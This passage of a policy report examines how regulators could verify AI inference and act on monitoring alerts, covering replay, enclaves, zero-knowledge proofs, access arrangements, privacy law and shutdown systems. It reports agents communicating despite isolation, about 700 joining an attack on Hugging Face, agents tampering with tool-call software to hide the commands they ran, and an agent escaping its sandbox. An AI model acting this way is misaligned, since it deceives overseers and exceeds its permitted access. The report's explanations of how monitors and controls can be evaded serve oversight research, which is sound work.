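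Operators could instead use software that gives the same result for any batch size. Cankaya reports that one such system reduced throughput by about 20%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes the performance loss in its V4 models as minimal.

| Method | What the operator must record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Seeds and settings | The declared model and settings probably produced the text | Leaves some freedom to choose tokens |
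| TOPLOC and similar fingerprints | 5 to 20 bytes of activations per token | The declared model processed the text | Doesn't show which model wrote it |
| Bit-exact replay | Seeds, chip type, software versions and batch size | The declared computation produced exactly this result | Fails if any recorded condition is wrong or missing |

### Whose chips run the replay

If the verifier runs the replay on its own chips, it can trust the result. But it needs the customers' text and the model's weights, which may be the operator's most valuable secret. With an open-weight model, a customer can already check the company that serves it. Karvonen and colleagues did this on a small scale with companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Developers of closed models are unlikely to send their weights to a regulator for this purpose, and even less likely to send them to a foreign government.

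The gateway paper assumes a separate facility that the verifier trusts to do the re-runs. The operator brings the challenged records and the weights there, and the verifier receives the results of the comparison but never the text. Both sides would have to inspect the facility, and the operator would want a tight limit on what could leave it.

If the replay runs on the operator's chips, the weights stay where they are, but the operator is checking its own work and could program the machine to report a match every time. The verifier can make this much harder, without trusting the chips, by controlling three things.

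The verifier can give the machine the prompt, the seed and the declared weights, but not the recorded answer. The machine then can't copy the answer, so it has to do the computation to return a result that matches the hash from months earlier. The verifier must also make sure, perhaps with the memory-wiping method described earlier, that nobody stored the answers on the machine beforehand.

Limiting a machine's output to a 32-byte hash keeps it from passing the weights or a customer's conversation to the verifier, and from sending the operator the results of a hidden job.

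It can also limit how much the machine computes. If the verifier knows that the declared work takes 50 seconds on these chips and requires the result within 55, the machine has little time for other work.

These controls work best with exact replay, because two hashes either match or don't. With Token-DiFR, the machine needs the recorded tokens to measure how far each one is from the expected choice, which would give a rigged machine the answer the verifier hopes to see. Accurate records of the operator's batch sizes and software versions are therefore more important when the hardware is untrusted.

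### A faithful replay can repeat a forbidden act

A successful replay shows that the operator described its work truthfully, but the work may still have been illegal. For example, if an operator declares that a certain model fully answered a request for help with a nerve agent, the re-run can match the record bit for bit even though the record describes a breach.

The gateway paper separates the two steps: testing whether the inputs and outputs match, then evaluating the work for compliance. The difficulty of the second step depends on the rule. Checking the weights against an approved list is simple, but for a rule against specified harms, a text monitor has to read the challenged records inside the facility and report whether they break the rule. It processes only the sampled records, so it will miss nearly all rare breaches.

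Replay also can't show whether inference is being used for reinforcement learning in violation of a ban on training. A model's attempts at a task are genuine inference and will replay correctly, even if the operator uses the best ones to train a new model elsewhere. To detect this, a verifier would have to find out where the outputs went.

### Enclaves

Re-running checks the work afterward, but an enclave can provide evidence while the work is happening. The enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that even the operator's own administrators cannot access.

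The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each processor. When software starts in the enclave, the hardware computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is an *attestation*. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate, then compares the hash with that of a program it has already examined. If the program also hashes the weights as it loads them, the attestation can identify the model.

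When a regulator receives only a probe's scores, an attestation could also prove which probe produced them. If the operator runs the model and the probe together in an enclave, the attestation covers both, and the regulator doesn't need to see any conversations. The same isolation can protect a customer's text from the operator.

Tests on Nvidia's H100 have generally found that enclaves slow large models by only a few percent. Encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the AI chip takes time, but a large model spends most of its time computing inside the chip. Enclaves are therefore the only method here that could plausibly cover every request on a busy service without slowing it much.

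However, an attestation covers one program on one processor. It doesn't show whether the operator is running a different program on another machine, so it can't enforce a rule against undeclared workloads unless every chip in the cluster has to produce an attestation. The hash also doesn't show whether the program works as it should. Someone has to read the code to check, because the enclave will attest to a flawed program too.

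The more serious weakness is that the operator owns the machine. Makers design enclaves mainly to protect a customer from software attacks by a cloud provider or another tenant. They generally don't claim to protect against an owner who can open the case and attach equipment to the circuit board. Researchers have repeatedly extracted protected data this way, sometimes including the keys that sign attestations. An operator with such a key could sign a false statement about any program. Inspectors can use seals, cameras and surprise visits to make physical attacks riskier, but remote proof then loses much of its convenience.

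States have a further reason to distrust enclaves, because the processor's maker could keep a copy of its key or build in a hidden fault that no software update could repair. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* cites a 2026 survey of ways to verify chips during design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An enclave therefore provides good evidence when the monitored party is a company with a reputation to lose and little interest in attacking hardware, but weak evidence between rival states.

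### Zero-knowledge proofs and FlashProve

A *zero-knowledge proof* uses mathematics, rather than trusted hardware, to convince the verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here, it proves that weights with a certain fingerprint produced a certain output, while keeping the weights secret.

To make the proof, the prover's software writes the model's computation as a huge system of equations, one for each small step. Checking every equation would take as much work as running the model, so the software encodes the steps as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the verifier compares them at a random point out of a billion, a false one has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing. Even one wrong step changes the encoding almost everywhere, so a few random checks will almost certainly expose it. Sampling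 ordinary records is much less likely to catch a single false record, because that record doesn't affect the others.

Until recently, this took too long to be useful for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would have taken more than 18 days.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November. Researchers from the company and several universities tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on a single H100 chip,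 which is more than 5,000 times as fast.

With FlashProve, the operator first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, and then makes a proof for each request. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes the speed to three choices. The amount of work depends on the 17 billion weights that Maverick uses for each token, not on all 400 billion. The system proves requests in batches after the model has answered, so it can process all their tokens in parallel. It also loads the weights piece by piece from ordinary memory, so one chip is enough.

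| Measure | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second in batches of 24, and 17 for a single request |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| Extra chip time | About 72 times that of normal inference on average, 94 times at the heaviest load |

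The checker needs no AI chip and never sees the weights, but it has to know which output the proof refers to. A customer checking an output already has the text. A regulator that isn't supposed to read conversations would need a version of the proof that refers to a hash of the text.

The last row of the table comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The baseline is standard inference software running the same model on eight H100s. At 72 times the chip time, a service that runs on 35,000 chips would need another 2.5 million chips to prove every answer.

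The proof is also only as sound as the software that checks it. Because Claude helped build FlashProve, the team stated and proved its main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The team also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test. But Pogorelec points out that the team doesn't promise that the three versions of the system (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) match. The program that makes the proofs has not been formally verified. A fault in that program shouldn't let a false proof through, because the checker would reject the proof, but the fault could leak information about the weights.

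In *Beyond Training*, Ansari estimated that cryptographic proofs of inference were five to ten years away. FlashProve suggests that this estimate was too cautious about speed, but its 1,024-token limit is still too short for an ordinary 9,000-token request, let alone an agent's 128,000 tokens. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois on how several groups have narrowed the gap between proving and running a model over the past two years. The summary describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

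### Proving only a sample

A regulator could demand proofs for only a random sample of answers. The operator would commit to all its outputs as it serves them, and the verifier would then choose which ones to have proved. FlashProve allows this because it makes its proofs after the answers are served. At 94 times the normal chip time, proving 3,200 requests takes as much computation as answering 300,800, which is 0.06% of a day's work for a service that handles 500 million requests a day. A sample of that size gives the same 96% chance of exposing an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its outputs. One chip could prove 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens in a little over eight hours.

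Proving only a sample of outputs leaves the rest unchecked, even if every proof is perfect. If one output in a million is false, the verifier needs 3 million proofs to find one, which would take up 56% of the service's daily computation. Sampling also removes the main benefit for customers, since a proof of someone else's answer doesn't show which model produced theirs. If an operator sends one customer's traffic to a different model, the verifier will probably never ask for a proof of it.

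A verifier that checks only a sample of requests could also get similar assurance from replay, which takes less computation than generating the answer did. A proof takes more, but the weights never leave the operator, nobody has to build a shared facility, and the verifier doesn't have to trust any chip. For two rival states, this may be worth 94 times the chip time on a few thousand requests. A domestic regulator that can send inspectors into a data centre has less reason to use proofs.

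The regulatory uses Razzaq lists for FlashProve include confirming that hardware serves only inference, or only approved models. The proofs show that the approved model produced certain outputs, which isn't enough on its own to establish either claim. An operator could supply the proofs using a tenth of its chips while the rest did something else. To rule that out, the verifier would also need hashes of all the traffic and an account of the chips' time.

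## Who holds the access and what the operator gives up

A replay or a proof can show whether a record is true, but someone still has to receive the record, read the alerts and decide whom to tell. That role could go to the operator, its cloud provider, an independent assessor inside the company, a government agency or an international verifier.

| Holder | What it could see in practice | Whom it answers to | What the operator gives up |
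|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Everything, including text and activations | Its owners and customers, and a regulator where the law requires reports | Some control over bad news |
| Cloud provider | Chip use, traffic volume and the operator's account | Its own owners, its contract with the operator, and the law | Secrecy about how much work it does |
| Assessor inside the company | Staff, internal data, stored transcripts and unreleased models | Its own board, within terms agreed with the operator | Secrecy of methods, and part of the say over publication |
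| Government agency | Documents and records, and text case by case | Courts and the legislature | The final say over publication, and perhaps the freedom to change its monitors |
| International verifier | Hashes, traffic volume and replay results | The governments that signed the treaty | Freedom to change hardware and serving software, and sole control of the weights |

Only the operator, or the cloud provider where it serves the model itself, routinely reads customers' conversations as they happen. Assessors and agencies work mostly from records, interviews and tests, and no treaty has yet created an international verifier.

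### The operator and its cloud provider

Leaving access with the operator requires the fewest changes. The operator already runs text monitors and probes, customers' text stays with the operator, and engineers can change the serving software whenever they like. A law would only add a duty to report. How much the public learns would then depend on what the operator notices and how the law defines a reportable event.

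In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later, because its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI also did not have to report the breach under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

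A reporting duty is easier to enforce when it covers facts the operator cannot overlook or dispute, such as monthly token totals, the number of alerts, and any hours when the monitor was not running.

A cloud provider is a useful second source of evidence on how much work an operator runs, but it has its own commercial interests. It earns more when the operator uses more chips, and the largest providers also sell models that compete with their customers' models. An operator that reports its usage in detail to one of these providers may be telling a competitor how fast its business is growing.

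### Assessors inside the company

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has had more access to AI companies' systems than most outsiders. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

From August to October, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage.

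Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence behind them, including a majority of what METR had found most informative. The terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and the company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that material had been redacted and describe it in general terms. Readers know that METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but they cannot check much of the reasoning.

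In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR staff get company laptops, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms leave Anthropic with much less control than it had over the November report.

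Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them. A month before the announcement, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It meets the usual test of financial independence because it takes no payment for these assessments, although it accepts free use of the models. But only a law or a binding contract could give it authority that Anthropic could not withdraw.

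Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships and wait out a cooling-off period when they move to or from the industry. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. But they think the two highest of their four assurance levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level. A verifier that suspects the operator therefore can't rely on embedded assessors alone.

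OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A request is weaker than a veto, but an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree to a delay.

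Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The commitment is voluntary, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors may start work before it is settled what they should audit against.

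None of these arrangements is designed to watch live traffic, and there is too much of it for the people involved to read. Six assessors who each read 200 conversations a day would cover about one in 417,000 on a service with 500 million daily requests. They could do more by testing the monitor. An assessor could send it forbidden requests without warning the operator's staff, confirm that nobody had quietly raised the alert threshold, and examine a random sample of the traffic it had passed. Examining that sample would show some customers' text to an outsider, so it would need its own privacy rules.

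### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

After the July breach, OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI also agreed to a separate investigation by two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

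METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigators' access. The investigators could answer seven agreed questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had received, and whether they had tried to hide their actions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the quality of the company's own investigation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators could not query the main model involved, an internal prototype that OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They also could not search the company's systems and had to ask staff for data.

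The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators pointed out what this search had missed, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, selected mostly by whether an agent had used a hidden message board, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board itself. From these they established that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

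The extra data let the investigators correct mistakes as well as add detail. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The investigators needed computing power almost as much as the documents. Many transcripts had millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's. They used roughly $400,000 in free credits, and OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, reading them all once would take nearly three hours at the lower limit and 16 minutes at the higher one.

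The investigators found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had tampered with the software that ran their tool calls, so that the record showed one command while the machine ran another. The cases they found were small experiments, and the steps that set up the deception were visible. A text monitor that reads tool calls still needs to get them from software that the agent cannot reach.

The investigation could not establish how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Before its work at OpenAI, METR had said that investigators in a full inquiry should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, possibly for weeks or months (as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).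 OpenAI granted interviews and, eventually, most of the transcripts, but not access to the model, so the investigators could not try to reproduce what it had done.

METR also acknowledged that it depended on goodwill. It wrote that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. The Redwood member's own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), calls the exercise an excellent precedent. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, and suggested legislation if companies would not offer it.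 Legal powers would give investigators less reason to worry about whether companies will invite them again.

The investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI 16 days after the last day they examined, and they worked from stored transcripts. The transcripts came from OpenAI's own test, so the investigators did not have to read customers' conversations, but an inquiry into misuse by a customer would require reading them.

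### Charnock and colleagues' access levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outsiders who test what a model can do. The paper aims to specify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for but does not define. The last column of the table extends these levels to live traffic, which the paper does not propose.

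| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable | The same access on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs, sometimes with reasoning; minimal information about the model | A minor update or a low-risk model | Reading customers' requests and answers |
| AL2 | Some internal values, such as token probabilities; substantial information | A significant jump in ability | Also reading internal values computed from customers' text |
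| AL3 | Activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune; comprehensive information | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result | Full activations for each request; fine-tuning would add nothing |

In a test, moving from AL1 to AL3 mostly exposes the operator's own secrets. On live traffic, the largest loss of privacy comes at AL1, because customers rather than evaluators wrote the prompts. The levels also leave out usage records, because an evaluator testing a model has no customers to identify. A monitor needs those records to link accounts.

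How long access lasts is a separate part of the proposal. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluations that range from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A live monitor would need access for as long as the service ran, so proposed protections that suit temporary access, such as supervised reading rooms and accounts that switch themselves off, would no longer fit. Audit trails and limits on each person's access to what the job requires would still be suitable.

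They also warn that evaluators who work with several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Operators already face this risk, since METR now has staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. With live access, an evaluator might also know what one company's customers had asked, and those customers have no say in the contract between the operator and the evaluator.

### Legal limits on government access

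Researchers disagree about how much a regulator normally sees. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) places regulators at grey-box or white-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who needs the provider's cooperation to learn more. The difference is one of legal powers. Article 92 of the EU AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model by demanding access to it, including its source code, but not to what customers ask it.

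In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but does not stop a company from scanning its own service. That changes if the government orders the scan. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, but upheld the tests because they served safety rather than ordinary law enforcement. A law requiring operators to monitor every conversation would probably face a similar analysis, and it would be more likely to be upheld if police could not freely use the alerts. Congress has avoided this question for images of child sexual abuse by requiring online providers to report the images they find but not to look for them.

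For stored data, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets stricter legal requirements for access to more revealing records. An agency can generally get a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena, and other account records with a court order based on specific facts. It generally needs a warrant for the text of communications, although a provider may disclose the text voluntarily in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Congress wrote the act's definitions for email and data processing, and they don't fit chatbots well.

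These procedures suit a request about one suspect better than a permanent feed. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. An AI operator could make the same objection to a law that let an agency demand usage records at any time. The government might answer that AI is a closely regulated industry, where inspectors have more freedom, but the Court said in *Patel* that it had recognised only four such industries, including firearms dealing and mining.

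European law limits the collection of communications records even when they exclude the content of the communications. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive that had required telecoms companies to keep everyone's traffic data for six months to two years. In *Schrems* (2015), the court held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed governments facing a serious threat to national security to order general retention of traffic data for a limited time, under independent review.

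Those cases concerned communication between people, and a court might see a conversation with a model differently. But the EU's rights to privacy and data protection also apply to chatbot users, and a law requiring every operator to store all its usage records for investigators would look much like the annulled directive. The General Data Protection Regulation also requires an operator to have a legal basis for scanning personal data, with stricter conditions for data about subjects such as health and political opinions.

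### Keeping monitoring from becoming surveillance

Opponents of official monitoring worry more about its later uses than its first. If an agency holds a searchable store of conversations to prevent biological attacks, other agencies will soon ask to use it to find tax evaders, undocumented migrants or a journalist's source. Each request may sound reasonable by itself. Supporters can reply that operators already scan the same text under their own rules, and that a statute would at least give customers rights they can enforce. That is a good argument for regulating the operator's monitor, but it doesn't justify moving the text to the government.

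In the safest arrangement, the operator keeps the text and the agency receives only confirmed alerts. A court would have to approve releasing a named account's conversations. Besides limiting the monitor's subjects, the statute could forbid other uses of the alerts and set a date for deleting unfounded ones. Charnock and colleagues recommend separating duties among people with access to a model. Similarly, if one body chooses the subjects and another receives the alerts, neither can easily use the system against its own opponents. A court order may take days, so the decision to block an answer would have to stay with the operator.

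An international verifier would find it even harder to get text. It would answer to several governments, some of them rivals of the operator's own government, and both the EU and the United States restrict the transfer of personal data to certain other countries. The gateway device described earlier would largely avoid this problem by giving the verifier only hashes. But the operator would have to record every software version, tell the verifier about any rewiring of its network, and bring its weights to a shared facility when the verifier challenged a record.

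### Private inference and the monitor inside the enclave

Private inference means running a model so that even the operator can't read the requests. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is one example. A customer's device encrypts each request so that only servers verified to be running software Apple has published for inspection can decrypt it. Apple designed the servers to delete the data after answering and to prevent its own administrators from seeing it.

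This protects customers against curious staff, hackers who break into the operator's logs, and governments that demand stored conversations. It also leaves the operator with little to monitor except account records and traffic volumes.

One proposal puts the monitor inside the enclave with the model. Before sending anything, the customer's device checks an attestation covering both programs. The monitor then reads the text, or a probe reads the activations, and the enclave releases only alerts. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, described earlier, already works on a similar principle.

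Alerts can leak information. An alert that names one of eight kinds of harm and one of four levels of severity has 32 possible values, or five bits. A hundred words of English compress to very roughly 600 bits, so a dishonest monitor could leak them in 120 alerts. With a limit of one alert per account per day, sent at a fixed hour, that would take four months. The limit would also delay a genuine warning by up to a day, but the enclave could still refuse a dangerous request immediately.

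Mistakes are harder to deal with. Most alerts may be false, as in the earlier example with ten false alarms for every real breach. An operator that sees only the alerts can't tell which are real, so it can't fairly suspend a customer based on an alert alone. It could ask the customer to release the conversation, but a guilty customer would refuse. Alternatively, the enclave could encrypt and store flagged conversations, with the key split between the operator and an outside body such as a court so that neither could read them alone. Flagged conversations would then no longer be completely private, and customers would have to trust both holders of the key.

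The monitor would also be harder to improve. Engineers normally study missed attacks and retrain on real traffic, and private inference hides both. They would have to rely on synthetic examples and volunteers. To spot a project spread over several weeks, the enclave would need to keep an encrypted history for each account, which conflicts with a promise to delete everything after answering.

The attestation protects customers in a way that an ordinary text monitor doesn't, because an operator that has to publish the monitor's hash can't secretly add subjects to the list. But someone still has to read each new version to learn what changed, and publishing it in full would help attackers practise against it. An independent assessor could inspect each version privately and sign its hash, though the operator would then have to wait for approval before every update.

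Apple's experience with photographs suggests that customers may reject even a well-designed system of this kind. In 2021 the company planned to have iPhones compare each picture with a list of known child abuse images before uploading it, and to alert Apple only after about 30 matches. Critics objected that a government could force Apple to add other images to the list. Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

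## From an alert to an enforcement decision

Apple planned to wait for about 30 matches because any single match could be a mistake. An operator that monitors AI conversations has the same problem, and its evidence is weaker. An alert is only an estimate that a conversation breaks a rule, and someone has to decide whether to refuse an answer, close an account, call the police or fine a company. The more serious actions need more certainty, because a mistaken report to the police can do lasting harm, while a wrongly refused answer is a nuisance.

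### Why most alerts are false

Suppose people hold a billion conversations a day with a model, and one in a million, or 1,000 a day, breaks a rule against specified harms. A monitor with a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 930 of these, along with about a million innocent conversations.

The operator can send everything flagged to a second monitor. If that monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it confirms 837 of the 930 true alerts and about 1,000 of the false ones.

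| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Chance that an alert is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 930 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Two monitors with independent errors | 837 | 1,000 | 46% |
| Two monitors, where the second wrongly flags 5% of the innocent conversations it receives | 837 | 50,000 | 1.6% |

The last row is included because monitors often make the same mistakes. If two monitors learned from similar examples, both may wrongly flag a toxicologist's question about nerve agents. They will probably also detect the same obvious breaches, so the second may confirm more than 90% of the true alerts. But it can confirm at most 930, and that small gain comes with 49,000 extra false alerts.

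An operator should therefore measure the second monitor's false positive rate on conversations that the first has already flagged, not on ordinary traffic. It can also give the two monitors different evidence, such as activations and text. OpenAI does this when monitoring its own training runs, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Classifiers check the activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

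The overlap largely determines how many reviewers the operator needs. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each alert and works eight hours a day, the independent pair of monitors requires 57 reviewers, the overlapping pair about 1,600, and a single monitor more than 31,000.

Whether an alert is good enough to act on depends on the action. If p is the chance that the alert is true, B the benefit of stopping a real breach and C the cost of acting against an innocent person, acting does more good than harm when

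p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

Suppose stopping a breach is worth 2,000 times the annoyance of a wrongly refused answer. Refusing is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a breach exceeds 0.05%, so even the single monitor's alerts justify it. If wrongly suspending an account does 500 times as much harm as wrongly refusing an answer, the probability has to exceed 20% to justify a suspension. Alerts from the independent pair of monitors meet that threshold, but those from the overlapping pair fall far below it. Nobody can measure B and C this precisely, but the calculation shows why an operator can let a program refuse answers and still need people to review suspensions.

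### How fast each action has to be

A monitor needs live access only for actions that must happen while the model is running. Stored evidence is enough for the rest, if the operator has kept it.

| Action | Time available | Access that must be live | Access that can be stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an answer | Under a second | Text or activations, with control of the output | None |
| End a session | Seconds to minutes | Text of the session, including tool calls | The account's earlier sessions |
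| Suspend an account | Minutes to days | The account identifier on each new request | Flagged text, usage records, links to other accounts |
| Throttle or halt a cluster | Seconds to hours | Outside signals or alerts, with control of jobs, network or power | The operator's declared work |
| Notify an authority | Hours if lives are at risk, otherwise days | None | Flagged text and the customer's identity |
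| Fine or sanction | Months or years | None | Committed records, replay results, and text if the rule concerns content |

Detecting a breach quickly helps only if the operator can then stop it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the network filtering around its sandbox, the isolated environment where it was supposed to stay, and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, an alert went out about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member acknowledged it within three more minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff shut it down manually, about two and a half hours after the alert. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's August rule gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the work.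 If this was one of those alerts, the run continued for about five times that long.

In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism. The monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests inference, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay comes from a cache in the permission system, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

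At 50 tokens a second, one agent can generate 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds. The roughly 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack could have generated 1.2 million tokens in the same time. The 35 seconds also exclude the time before the decision, so if staff take 30 minutes to decide, the agent can run for 30 minutes and 35 seconds.

If Control Room fails, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software rejects all the inference requests it covers. This means an attacker can't keep a job running by disabling the system that would stop it. But a fault in Control Room also halts every research job that depends on it. A company can accept that risk more easily for its research than for a service with millions of customers. OpenAI's customer-facing service has separate shutdown arrangements, and the 35-second figure doesn't apply to it.

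### Who can halt a cluster

A cloud provider can also stop an operator that rents its chips. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could refuse to host an unlicensed model or disable a system that spreads like a computer worm. They compare providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding. But a provider that only rents out machines can't single out one conversation. If a service handles 500 million requests a day, halting it for an hour would make about 21 million requests fail, nearly all of them legitimate. The provider can do less damage by throttling the service, which means limiting the operator's chips or traffic during the investigation.

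American politicians disagree about who should be able to order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September, would leave control of the switch with the companies. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that same month telling officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works.

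The September incident supports regular checks, since OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically. But a switch that works on one research cluster may not work on a public service. Stan reports that experts point out that large models run in data centres around the world, which are designed to keep working when one part fails, and that a company may not control all of them.

### What each kind of evidence can justify

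When a verifier detects an unusual outside signal, it can ask the operator for an explanation and the matching records by a deadline. It shouldn't impose a penalty, because the signal doesn't show what the chips were doing. For example, if traffic between two racks triples overnight, the operator may have started training or installed new software.

A failed replay, in which the re-run doesn't match the record, justifies an inspection. The cause could be fraud, a software bug or a wrongly recorded batch size. Inspectors can examine the serving software, repeat the run under the recorded conditions and challenge other records from the same machines. If correcting the batch size removes all the mismatches, the operator has a record-keeping problem. If the mismatches occur only for one customer or one model, fraud is more likely.

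Stored text can support a penalty because the accused can read it and dispute its meaning, and a court can compare it with the wording of the rule. Neither the accused nor a court can do this with a probe's score. A civil claim must usually be shown to be more likely true than not, and a criminal conviction requires much stronger proof. Even the 46% probability from the independent pair of monitors would fall short of the civil standard if nobody read the conversation.

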